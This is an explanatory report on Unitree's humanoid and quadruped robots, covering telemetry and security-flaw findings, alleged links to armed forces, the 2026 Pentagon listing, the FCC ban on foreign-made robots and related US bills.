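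Later papers have mostly repeated the telemetry finding or tested something else. *Not an Accident* (2026), a study of humanoid safety software from October, lists telemetry among the known risks but cites earlier work for it. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) is a separate investigation of the Bluetooth signals, network traffic and physical ports of Unitree's Go2 quadruped. It adds evidence about Unitree's security in general, but not about the data a G1 sends every five minutes.

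Replicating the test would not be difficult. A laboratory could record a G1's network traffic for a month, using the camera and chatbot some of the time, and repeat the test in another country and after each software update. No such study appears to have been published.

### What Unitree tells owners

Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy notice, request for consent or way to opt out on the G1. The robot's connections opened within five seconds of startup, and its software restarted any reporting program that he stopped. He argues that this breaks European data protection law, but he does not cite a ruling by a regulator.

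Unitree replied on 29 September 2025. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company said its robots are offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user allows it. It said that connected robots send basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, and that it does not collect private data without consent. It also promised to improve how users manage permissions.

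Both accounts could be true. A robot that starts offline will connect within seconds once its owner has given it a Wi-Fi password. But people who connect a robot to get updates may not have agreed to send its maker a report every five minutes. These reports also include the position of every joint, which is more than the term "health status" suggests.

Unitree publishes a privacy policy for the phone app that controls its quadrupeds. It discloses that the company collects information about how people operate the robot, such as the walking mode they choose. The policy applies to the quadruped app, not to data that a humanoid sends on its own.

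Mayoral-Vilches and Unitree also disagree about where the servers are. Mayoral-Vilches places them in China, while Unitree says they are in Singapore or the user's own region. The G1's settings list one server address for China and a default address with "global" in its name. The default address is consistent with Unitree's account but doesn't prove where the server is. Even if the servers are outside China, the legal concern that Rush Doshi raised at the hearing remains, because Unitree is a Chinese company subject to Chinese intelligence law.

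Sending this kind of data is normal in the industry. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* says the four-legged robot sends the company its serial number, distance walked, number of falls and some high-level information about the maps it makes. Owners can switch this off on the Enterprise version but not on the Explorer. The clearest difference from the G1 is that Boston Dynamics publishes a list of the data its robot sends.

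### Flaws that let outsiders in

The evidence that outsiders could take control of Unitree robots is much stronger, because several researchers have demonstrated it on different models.

The first case to attract wide attention was the Go1, a four-legged robot from 2021. Makris and Finisterre found that it came with a remote-access service that Unitree had not documented. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that outsiders could see the robots' locations and watch live video from any that were online. If the owner had kept the default password, they could also control the robot. The two men tested this on each other's machines. They also found that robots at universities including MIT and Princeton could have been vulnerable at some point.

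Unitree denied that this was a deliberate backdoor. In a statement published in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, it said hackers had illegally obtained a key to a cloud service run by another company. It argued that a backdoor requires concealment and intent, but any user could log in and find these files, and the service was meant to demonstrate remote control. It said it changed the key on 24 March 2025 and shut the service down five days later.

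The argument about concealment is only partly convincing, because owners could find the file but Unitree had not told them about the feature. But an insecure remote-control service is a plausible mistake for a young company. Makris told Axios that he could not tell whether Unitree had intended surveillance or been sloppy. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, went further than the people who found the service and called it intentional.

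Unitree was slow to respond until the flaw became public. The timeline in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, a group of security researchers in Austin, Texas, begins with a message to the company in December 2023. Unitree disabled the key in March 2025, within two days of publication.

Its statement also said that newer models were unaffected. That was true of this service, but six months later Makris and Finisterre published a different flaw in the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw was in the Bluetooth connection used to set up Wi-Fi. An attacker within range could take complete control of a robot and then use it to infect others nearby. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot.

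The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). The researchers went public on 20 September. Nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, as Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

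The US National Vulnerability Database added two more flaws in February 2026. *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes how an attacker on the same network as a Go2 can plant code on it that survives a restart. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) concerns the protection on Unitree's software updates.

In August, researcher Olivier Laflamme showed that he could take over a G1 wirelessly after about three months of work. Paganini (2026) reported in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme could then use the robot to attack another one nearby. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far an infection would spread through a warehouse. An attacker who controlled a robot could spy through its camera and microphones or switch off its collision detection, which matters because the robot weighs 35 kilograms or more.

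Laflamme had to obtain a separate key for each robot, which suggests that Unitree had by then replaced the shared key that made the 2025 Bluetooth attack so easy. The company had also become easier to deal with. It fixed the cloud-service part of the problem about two months after his report and paid him $5,000, and he praised its cooperation.

The flaws in the robot itself take longer to fix. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the Bluetooth flaw as high severity and lists software versions up to 1.5.2 as affected. No release had been confirmed to fix it when Laflamme published his findings, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The cloud fix did stop attackers from using their own accounts to get the keys to other people's robots.

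Owners can reduce the risk without waiting for Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that owners should turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. CIIRC recommends blocking direct internet access and allowing only approved connections. Keeping a robot entirely offline would also stop the reports, but the owner would lose remote management and online updates.

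### Are other robots safer?

Nobody has published a test that runs the same checks on a G1 and its main competitors. Counting known flaws is a poor substitute, because a robot that few outsiders can buy will have fewer published flaws even if it is no more secure. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), the best available comparison, covers six platforms. It notes that each of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots has its own cryptographic keys, whereas Unitree has used the same credentials across whole fleets. Separate keys are safer because breaking into one robot does not automatically open the others. But Sabouri relied on public documents and known flaws, and warned that these may not reflect what is inside the machines. His survey also cites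 published flaws in robots from Ghost Robotics, an American maker of quadrupeds, so security flaws are not confined to Chinese companies.

Mayoral-Vilches gave the G1's security a B+ and called it the most mature he had seen in a commercial robot, although he also called the robot a Trojan horse. His assessment is inconsistent in its details. In his comparison, he credits the G1 with having no secrets written into its software, but the same paper describes a key built into every G1. He also lowers the grade to B in the conclusion.

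South Korean researchers have also warned about robots in general. *피지컬AI도 보안 비상…상용 로봇 3종서 38개 취약점 발견* (김, 2026) reported on a June talk in which Kim Soo-hyung of the state-funded institute ETRI said that an AI tool, given only the product names, had found 38 vulnerabilities in three commercial robots. The article does not identify the robots. It calls the tool "Cybersecurity AI", which is also the name of an Alias Robotics product, so the finding may not be independent support for the company's warnings.

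Other Chinese companies have set up ways for researchers to report flaws. UBTECH's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* promises an initial reply within five working days but offers no permanent bounty scheme. AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) appeared on 4 September, a week after Laflamme published his findings. Such policies make a company more likely to hear about flaws, but they are little evidence of how many its robots have.

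### From access to espionage

Mayoral-Vilches's tests show what data left the G1, but he could not see who read it on the servers or what they did with it. The tests therefore don't support his claim that deploying a G1 is equivalent to installing a foreign intelligence platform. Establishing espionage would require evidence such as server records, a leaked government order, or an intrusion that investigators had traced to a state, and none of the published tests provides any.

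The researchers who found the Go1 flaw did not claim that anyone had exploited it. They wrote that whether someone had abused the service "does not matter", because its undisclosed presence was bad enough. That position is sensible for security researchers, whose job is to fix flaws, but it is less helpful for finding out whether China has spied through a robot.

Alias Robotics also stood to gain from alarming conclusions. In a second experiment, its researchers installed the company's Cybersecurity AI tool on the G1. The tool mapped the robot's connections to Unitree's servers and prepared attacks on them, which the researchers did not carry out. This showed that a hijacked robot could become a base for attacking other computers. Mayoral-Vilches then concluded that only AI tools like his company's could defend against such attacks. His commercial interest is a reason to discount the rhetoric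 more than the recording, because anyone with a G1 and the right skills could check the recording.

The lack of proof does not clear Unitree, because an intelligence service could turn on data collection for one chosen robot while a laboratory's robot behaved normally. The US government later cited cyber risk when it restricted Chinese robots, but this was also a judgement about what could happen. Unitree's alleged military ties might make misuse more likely, though recordings of a robot's network traffic cannot show whether those ties exist.

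## Evidence of links between Unitree and armed forces

China's army has put weapons on Unitree's quadruped robots and filmed them. The footage does not show whether Unitree sold the army those robots or helped to arm them. American lawmakers and the Pentagon have linked the company to the Chinese military on different grounds, with evidence of varying quality.

### Armed robots in three countries

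In August 2022, a Russian report showed a robot dog with a mounted rocket launcher, and Unitree denied reports that Russia's armed forces were using its Go1. This is the weakest case because a picture may identify a model, but it doesn't show who bought the machine or whether any military unit uses it.

The evidence linking Unitree's robots to the US armed forces is much firmer. In September 2023, US Marines tested a Go1 carrying an M72 anti-tank rocket launcher at their base at Twentynine Palms in California. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, dates the test to November, but the defence news site The War Zone had already reported it on 18 October. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that the US military had helped to fund.

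The evidence that China's army has used Unitree robots is also strong, because it comes from Chinese state media. In May 2024, the state broadcaster showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back during Golden Dragon, a joint exercise with Cambodia. A Chinese soldier said it could replace people in "reconnaissance and target strikes". Kharon identified the Unitree robot in the exercise as a B1, while The Guardian identified it as the smaller Go2.

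An army propaganda video from April 2025 shows a robot firing a rifle, then a close-up of the Go2's logo, which leaves less doubt about the model. In July 2025, a vocational college in Chongqing published images of two Unitree robot dogs at a training exercise. One had a rifle, and the other launched a rocket across an athletics field.

These are all demonstrations or exercises, filmed by people who wanted the army to look advanced. The footage doesn't show that armed robot dogs are standard equipment or that any have been used in combat. Analysts told Kharon that such robots probably had limited battlefield use for now.

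### What Unitree says, and what resale explains

In 2022, Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other companies publicly pledged not to weaponise their robots "or enable others to do so". Unitree said in May 2024 that it does not sell to China's army. In August 2025, it said it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to War on the Rocks' *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*.

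The Chongqing demonstration fits that account, since state media credited it to students, staff and a military training team. It is unclear how the army got the other robots, but it would not have needed Unitree's help. The company has sold robot dogs for less than $3,000, and dealers resell them around the world. One American company sells them with a flamethrower attached.

The footage is therefore weak evidence of Unitree's intent, because it would look much the same whether the company was secretly supplying the army or refusing to deal with it. If the rifle proved that Unitree wanted to arm China, the Marines' test would also prove that it wanted to arm the United States.

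Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in a December 2022 procurement record that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". This purchase is hard to reconcile with the pledge, in which the companies promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". But Unitree may not have known the university's purpose if a dealer handled the sale.

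A contract with the army would be stronger evidence, especially one that included training or custom work. In May 2025, the army invited bids to supply and install a humanoid robot and provide technical training. Reuters could not determine whether anyone won the contract, according to Humanoid.guide's *China accelerates research into military humanoid robots*. Reuters also could not determine whether anyone won a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reported.

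Unitree's denials also have limited value. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 would make it illegal for the company to disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots. War on the Rocks argues that Unitree "isn't really lying", but that China's system gives the army access to civilian technology without a company's consent. If so, even a true denial could offer little reassurance to a foreign defence ministry, which has to consider what China's army can get as well as what Unitree intends.

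### The May 2025 letter

On 6 May 2025, 24 Republican and Democratic members of the House China committee asked the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to investigate Unitree. Their letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025) also asked them to consider adding the company to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies; the Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms on it; and the Covered List, which names equipment that the FCC considers an unacceptable security risk.

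The letter alleges "direct support" for China's army by Chinese robot makers and gives Unitree as the main example. It cites the rifle-carrying dog, sales to police and to two universities known for weapons research, and Wang Xingxing's prominent seat at a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025. It also says that Unitree is based in a zone designated for military-civil fusion and received emergency government money that saved it from collapse.

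The supporting evidence varies widely in quality. Chinese procurement notices support the claims about police and university customers, although the title of the notice cited for Beihang University describes a purchase of force-feedback gloves. The source cited for the claim that Unitree upgraded its B2 quadruped with "military-grade" thermal imaging is a post on the Chinese platform Toutiao by a user called "Unaging Captain".

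The most serious allegation is that Unitree signed a formal partnership in 2025 with Chongqing Jianshe, which, according to the letter, is one of the developers of the army's robot "wolf". That would link Unitree directly to a weapons programme. The letter presents the partnership as fact, but its sources are a post on the Chinese social media platform WeChat and an article whose title calls the cooperation "speculation".

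It also exaggerates the size of the technology fund with which it says Hangzhou backs Unitree, giving it as $140 billion. A later request to the Pentagon gives the size as 140 billion yuan, or about $20 billion, and Kharon puts it at $14 billion. None of these figures is the amount Unitree received.

The US Army is the only army for which the letter cites purchasing documents. It approved waivers to buy two Go1s in September 2023 and a Go2 a year later, on the grounds that no suitable American product was available. The lawmakers cited these waivers as evidence that Unitree robots had reached defence sites, which is a fair concern. But the waivers also show that an army can want a cheap research robot from a company that isn't a military contractor.

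Three Republican committee chairmen made the later request in December 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek* (2025) repeats the arguments about the Cambodia exercise, state funding and the fusion zone, but its entry on Unitree does not mention Jianshe.

### The June 2026 listing

The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026. It had published a very similar list in February and withdrawn it without explanation. Lawmakers had been asking for the listing since well before the gala, so the kung fu routine is unlikely to have prompted it.

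The legal test is broader than the list's name suggests. Under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, a company qualifies only if it does business in the United States, even indirectly. It must also either be owned by, controlled by, affiliated with or acting for certain Chinese military, security or government bodies, or be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) notes that the links can be indirect.

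The Pentagon says Unitree meets both conditions. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes Unitree as indirectly owned by, and affiliated with, the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies. That probably refers at least partly to the stake held by China Mobile, which the commission owns. The notice also calls Unitree a fusion contributor because it knowingly received state assistance as a "little giant", the designation Malchano mentioned to Congress. The solar panel maker JA Solar is on the list partly for the same reason.

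Unitree's entry does not mention China's army, the rifle or the universities. The notice does say that the camera maker Hikvision and the router maker TP-Link are "directly affiliated" with the army. It also cites military-civil fusion zones as grounds for listing BYD, DJI and the lidar maker Hesai. It does not cite them for Unitree, even though both congressional letters had done so. Officials may hold classified evidence, since the law requires them to publish only the unclassified part of the list. The published grounds show state investment and support, which is much less than the phrase "Chinese military company" implies.

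The listing is not a formal sanction (The National, 2026), and its immediate consequences were modest. From 30 June 2026, the Pentagon could not sign or renew contracts with Unitree, and a year later it must also stop buying Unitree's products through other suppliers. DLA Piper (2026) describes the law as mainly a disclosure requirement, but warns that a listing can lead to action by other agencies.

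The company faces a more serious risk because the US president must report to Congress on whether listed firms also belong on a separate Treasury list. Americans cannot trade shares in companies on that list, and Unitree's shares have been publicly traded since August.

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". On 22 June, Beijing announced measures against dozens of American companies. It did not call them retaliation, but the law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought the timing and targets strongly suggested they were.

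Unitree does not appear to have replied publicly or sued. WilmerHale reported that several newly listed companies, which it did not name, were considering lawsuits. It also said the Pentagon had so far defended its listings successfully because courts generally defer to it. A company can also ask the Pentagon to reconsider, but must provide evidence that it should not be on the list.

### From kung fu to combat

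Malchano had described robots like Unitree's as dual-use in March, and some of what the gala robots did would help a soldier. A robot that can keep its balance on landing and get up after a fall is more useful in a damaged building. The group coordination would be harder to transfer to combat because it relied on a central station sending each robot a planned path. An enemy could jam the signal, and its actions would not be known in advance.

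China's army is interested in humanoid robots. AsiaOne's *From dance floor to war* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 100 Chinese documents, found that research into military humanoids had accelerated in 2025 and 2026. In one study, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology modelled six robots helping troops clear a building room by room. They assumed equipment that might be available in five to ten years, but did not specify what weapons the robots would carry or how they would treat civilians. A developer quoted in CBS News' *Humanoid robot soldiers likely only 5-10 years away* gave the same time frame.

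Reuters found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. It described the robots as energy-intensive and unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Several obstacles remain that the gala did not test:

- **Power and strength.** A G1's battery lasts about two hours. The original version struggled to hold 2 kilograms at arm's length, and an assault rifle weighs more than 3, though newer motors have probably helped.
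- **Terrain.** The stage was flat and the robots knew its layout. In June 2026, the army budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect training data for humanoids, including data on which ground they can cross, so it evidently does not consider the problem solved.
- **Targeting.** The sword routine had no targets to choose. An article in the army's newspaper in July 2025 discussed letting robots fire at a living target after a human had verified it. The army has also shown a robot that copies a soldier's movements in near real time, according to NextGen Defense. That leaves the decisions to a person but requires a reliable connection.
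- **Cost.** A G1 costs several times as much as Unitree's cheapest robot dogs, so it has to do something the dogs cannot.

Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defence and Security Research, told Reuters that hands and feet could in theory make humanoids useful in buildings, tunnels and ships. But for simpler scouting and supply missions, she expected robots with four legs, wheels or tracks to be cheaper and easier to deploy in large numbers.

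Dennis Hong, a roboticist at UCLA, argued for military robots in general, saying that an army can accept losing a machine if it saves a soldier. By that reasoning, Unitree's low prices may matter more to an army than its robots' ability to do backflips.

Sunny Cheung, a China specialist at the Jamestown Foundation, warned in testimony to a US commission that robots acting with less human oversight could give China an edge in fast-moving conflicts (Cheung, 2025). He added that the Chinese army's centralised command might slow the move to full autonomy.

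The US Army also launched a competition for "militarised humanoid capabilities" in 2025, with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. In *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, Terrill (2026) judged in October that mass-produced robot soldiers were still a long way off.

Chinese defence companies displayed their own machines at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, says these included humanoids for riot control. But the entry's summary is AI-generated, and its explanation describes an unrelated incident with a robot shop assistant. People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026) is more reliable. It describes police equipment, including a robot dog that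 fires a net at suspects from five to ten metres away, and lists Unitree among the civilian exhibitors.

The military humanoid at the show came from the state aircraft maker AVIC, which is developing it to load missiles and fly older planes. AVIC says the robot can handle up to 15 kilograms and that two or three could do a loading job that now takes four to six people. Three together could lift only 45 kilograms, about half the weight of a small air-to-air missile, so they would presumably need a hoist. The robot jogs at 3 kilometres per hour, slower than most people walk, while Unitree's robots crossed the gala stage at up to 14. Acrobatic speed is not a priority for at least some of the jobs that China's defence industry has in mind.

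## US restrictions and what prompted them

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned the sale of new foreign-made mobile robots in the United States. The ban covers robots from all foreign countries, not only those made by Unitree or in China, and it can also cover robots that an American company assembles in the United States from imported parts. Models that already had FCC authorization can stay on sale.

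### How the ban works

Most electronic devices need an FCC equipment authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the agency's Covered List cannot get one. Putting a type of robot on the list therefore keeps new models out of the country without anyone having to inspect a particular robot or show that it is unsafe.

Under a 2019 law, the FCC can add equipment to the list only after national security authorities find that it poses an unacceptable risk, and the FCC must then add it. The White House convened a group of agencies, which sent the FCC two determinations on 27 July, one about robots and one about power inverters, which convert current between solar panels or batteries and the grid. The FCC listed both the next day, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*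 (2026).

The agencies gave two reasons for the robot ban. They concluded that reliance on foreign robots was a supply-chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security, and that the robots' network connections created a cyber risk to critical infrastructure. They warned that hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans, or could take control of the machines. The two stated risks do not include military use, which featured heavily in the congressional letters about Unitree.

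The robot determination relies heavily on specific, dated incidents, according to a law firm's briefing, K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). One was a flaw discovered in early 2026 that exposed camera feeds and interior maps from thousands of household robots, according to another firm's briefing, Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). This was probably the DJI vacuum case that Doshi had described to Congress in March. The case is good evidence that one badly secured product can expose the inside of thousands of homes, but weaker evidence for a ban based on the country of production, because a US-made robot with the same flaw would have exposed just as much.

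The FCC (2026) said in a fact sheet that people could keep using robots they already owned, and that the ban did not affect the federal government's purchase or use of robots. Limits on government purchases have to come from other laws.

### Which robots count as foreign

The determination has a four-part definition of an "advanced robotic device". By Sidley's account, the device must:

- move over the ground
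- operate at a distance from a human operator
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock
- contain a sensor, a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls it

A G1 meets all four conditions, and so do many robot vacuums and lawn mowers. The software can include AI model weights (the learned numbers in a trained model), whether they run on the robot or on a remote server. The definition excludes connected vehicles, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial robots. The ban therefore does not cover factory arms like those on which South Korea imposed anti-dumping duties.

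The speed threshold is a poor match for the concern about telemetry. In the ten-minute recording of a G1 from 2025, traffic to the two servers averaged about 3 kilobits per second, so a robot with a connection too slow to meet the definition could still send its maker the same reports. The threshold makes more sense as a rough test of whether a robot could stream video.

To define "foreign-produced", the agencies borrowed a standard from the Buy American Act, which governs federal purchases. A robot counts as domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65 per cent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 per cent in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. A robot that meets the standard needs no exemption from the ban, though it may still need an ordinary equipment authorization.

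This standard measures dependence on foreign suppliers much better than it measures cyber risk. It does not consider where the robot was designed, as Sidley points out, or who wrote its software. A robot built in an American factory from mostly American parts would count as domestic even if it ran Chinese control software. A camera or radio module may also make up only a small part of a robot's cost, though it is far more useful to a hacker than a leg is.

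### Four examples

If the G1 received its equipment authorization before 28 July, dealers can still import and sell it, and a buyer such as a university can use it. The rule depends on when the model was authorized, not when the robot was made, so the restrictions apply even to a finished robot in a warehouse if its model had no authorization by that day.

Under rules that took effect in December 2025, the ban would have blocked even minor security patches for such a robot. On the day of the ban, the FCC waived those rules until at least 1 January 2029 for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, but not for hardware changes. The waiver was sensible, because a G1 with a known Bluetooth flaw is more dangerous if nobody can fix it. But it also keeps open the update channel that Robbins had described to Congress as giving a robot's maker lasting access.

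The ban would cover new Unitree models made in China and new variants of old ones, since Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that each variant needs its own authorization. It probably affects the G1+, which Unitree released in September, unless the company had the robot authorized before the ban. Unitree could ask the Pentagon for an exemption, but the Pentagon had added the company to the list of Chinese military companies only seven weeks before the ban.

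A delivery robot built in South Korea, a US ally, would also count as foreign, even if all its parts came from the United States. At the March hearing, Doshi had proposed a common robot market with allies such as Japan. The ban instead applies to allies' robots just as it does to Chinese ones until the Pentagon exempts them.

A robot that an American company builds in Ohio also counts as foreign if only 60 per cent of its parts, by cost, are American. If the parts cost $10,000 in total, the company spends $6,000 on American parts and needs to spend more than $6,500. If American replacements cost the same as the imports, the company has to replace slightly more than $500 worth of imported parts. If they cost twice as much, replacing $400 worth is enough, because American parts would then account for $6,800 out of $10,400, or 65.4 per cent. Expensive American parts therefore make the standard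 easier to meet, but they also make the robot harder to sell.

This standard is particularly hard for humanoid makers to meet. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that powered joints make up at least half the cost of a humanoid's parts, so a company that imports all its joints cannot reach 65 per cent. Fox News' opinion piece *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen* supports restrictions but acknowledges that American companies do not yet make motors and magnets competitively.

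### Exemptions

Makers of foreign robots have until 1 January 2028 to apply for a "Conditional Approval". The Pentagon, which the documents call the Department of War, decides alone and can exempt a single product or a whole class.

An applicant must disclose its owners, its suppliers, and the countries where it designed the robot and its software. It must also submit a plan with deadlines for moving production to the United States, including how many people it will hire, how much factory space it will add, and how much it will invest. A company officer must certify the application, and the company must then report its progress every quarter. The Pentagon can withdraw an approval and permanently bar the company from reapplying.

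The disclosures about ownership and software are relevant to security, unlike the hiring targets. Sidley describes the process as industrial policy, which is a fair description of the production plan. Companies also face a difficult choice, because they have to disclose confidential details of their supply chains before they know whether the Pentagon will grant approval.

The first exemptions came six weeks after the ban, on 9 September, when the FCC announced that the Pentagon had cleared four lawn mowers from Husqvarna, a Swedish company, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). In October, the US chipmaker Intel received an exemption for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. No Chinese humanoid maker appears to have received an exemption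 by early December. Two cases are limited evidence, but they fit Morrison Foerster's observation that the ban is widely seen as aimed at China, although it applies to every country.

New rules in October could also affect robots indirectly, by letting the FCC block a device because it contains a component from a company on the Covered List. TechRadar reported that the agency had used the rules against two unnamed gadgets with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. Unlike the 65 per cent standard, the rules deal with suspect parts directly. But they apply only to parts from companies named on the list, and the 28 July version did not name Unitree or any other humanoid maker.

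### Bills in Congress

On 22 July, six days before the ban, the House of Representatives passed its version of the annual defence bill. Section 163 would bar the Pentagon from buying or using humanoid robots that "foreign adversaries" produce, develop or control. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Richard Chen, 2026) presented the vote as part of a wider tightening of restrictions on Chinese technology.

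The provision is much narrower than the FCC's ban. It applies only to the military and excludes assistive medical devices, industrial robots permanently installed in factories, and quadrupeds, even though the Unitree robots that the US Army obtained waivers to buy in 2023 and 2024 were all quadrupeds. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the practical effect is likely to be limited because other rules already restrict what the Pentagon can buy. One of these rules, the June listing, stops the Pentagon from signing contracts with Unitree.

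The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the defence bill on 8 December. Congress had not yet passed it, and the two chambers seemed to disagree about how to proceed. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate wanted to combine it with many other measures, including one to keep the government funded. The procurement title of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no section on humanoid robots, although the House had put its prohibition there in July. Negotiators may have dropped the prohibition or moved it elsewhere in the 4,110-page bill.

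Two measures are called the GUARD Act. One is Section 163, the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act. The other is a separate bill, the Guarding the U.S. Against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act, which the Republicans John Moolenaar and Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Jennifer McClellan introduced on 3 June, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The US House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026) concerns imports rather than military purchases. It would require national security agencies to begin reviewing humanoid and quadruped robots from China and other countries. An agency that made a determination would have 30 days to report it to Congress. Other security agencies would have 180 days to review the determination and report their own conclusions.

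On 22 July, the same day as the defence vote, Robbins (2026) urged a House subcommittee to advance the bill. He also wanted public investment in supplies such as rare-earth magnets. The bill does not appear to have advanced since, and the FCC's ban removed much of the need for it. The bill would still create a review process that reports to Congress, whereas the White House could change the current policy through a new determination.

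Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, have proposed the American Security Robotics Act. It would stop the federal government from buying or operating most Chinese humanoids, which the FCC's ban does not do. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Objections and costs

Beijing quickly accused the United States of protectionism, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The exemption process partly supports that complaint because it asks companies to promise American jobs and factories. The treatment of allies also supports it, since worries about Chinese intelligence law don't justify blocking products such as a Swedish lawn mower.

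Protecting an industry is hard to separate from reducing dependence on a rival, because a country that wants an alternative to Chinese suppliers needs someone else to make the robots. China has also restricted trade in robots on security grounds, announcing export controls on legged robots in November.

Chinese robot makers worried most about losing access to the US market for future products, according to Charlene Chen (2026) in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*. The damage to Unitree should build slowly, because it can keep selling models that are already authorized. But those models will age, and the United States was one of the two largest foreign buyers of Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds in the first seven months of 2026. The ban evidently did not frighten investors much, since Unitree's shares soared when they began trading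 three weeks later.

American university laboratories have more to lose than American factories because the laboratories are the ones using Unitree's robots. Under the ban, Xuesu Xiao's laboratory at George Mason University can keep its Unitree quadrupeds and buy more of the same authorized model. When those models wear out or Unitree stops making them, a laboratory would need a robot that is exempt or counts as American, which would probably cost much more.

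That could slow down the research American companies need to catch up. It could also create enough demand to persuade someone to build a cheap American research robot. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly such a robot appears, and the 65 per cent standard makes it harder to build one cheaply.

Korean companies may gain less from the US restrictions than the phrase "ban on Chinese robots" suggests. Nam expected the restrictions to help Korean parts suppliers, while Jin expected little short-term benefit for Korean robot companies. The details of the ban support Jin's view, because Korean robots need an exemption just as Chinese ones do, and Korean parts in an American robot count as foreign content. For an American robot to count as domestic, imported parts must make up less than 35 per cent of its total cost, and less than 25 per cent from 2029. Korean suppliers would have to compete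 for that shrinking share, sell to companies with exemptions, or make their parts in the United States.

Hyundai is in a better position because it owns Boston Dynamics. The standard does not depend on ownership, so a robot that Boston Dynamics builds in the United States counts as domestic if enough of its parts are American. Such a robot would face less competition from new Unitree models, and much of the benefit would go to Hyundai, a Korean company.

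### Did the gala prompt the ban?

Unitree's robots swung swords on television in February 2026, a witness mentioned them to Congress in March, and by the end of July their successors could not enter the American market. The two official findings behind the ban were about hacking and supply chains. *Robots Threaten National Security*, a blog post from the testing company Intertek, linked the ban to the robots' performances, calling it unsurprising after the year's "karate-kicking" humanoids, but its writer was worried about weapons.

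Efforts to restrict Chinese robots were also well under way before the February 2026 show, so it cannot have caused them. In May 2025, members of the House China committee asked the FCC to consider putting Unitree on its Covered List. By September 2025, the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi had proposed "robot security" provisions covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025). In November, the Republican Bill Cassidy and the Democrat Chris Coons drafted the US Senate's *ROBOT Act of 2025* (2025), aimed at humanoids from certain countries.

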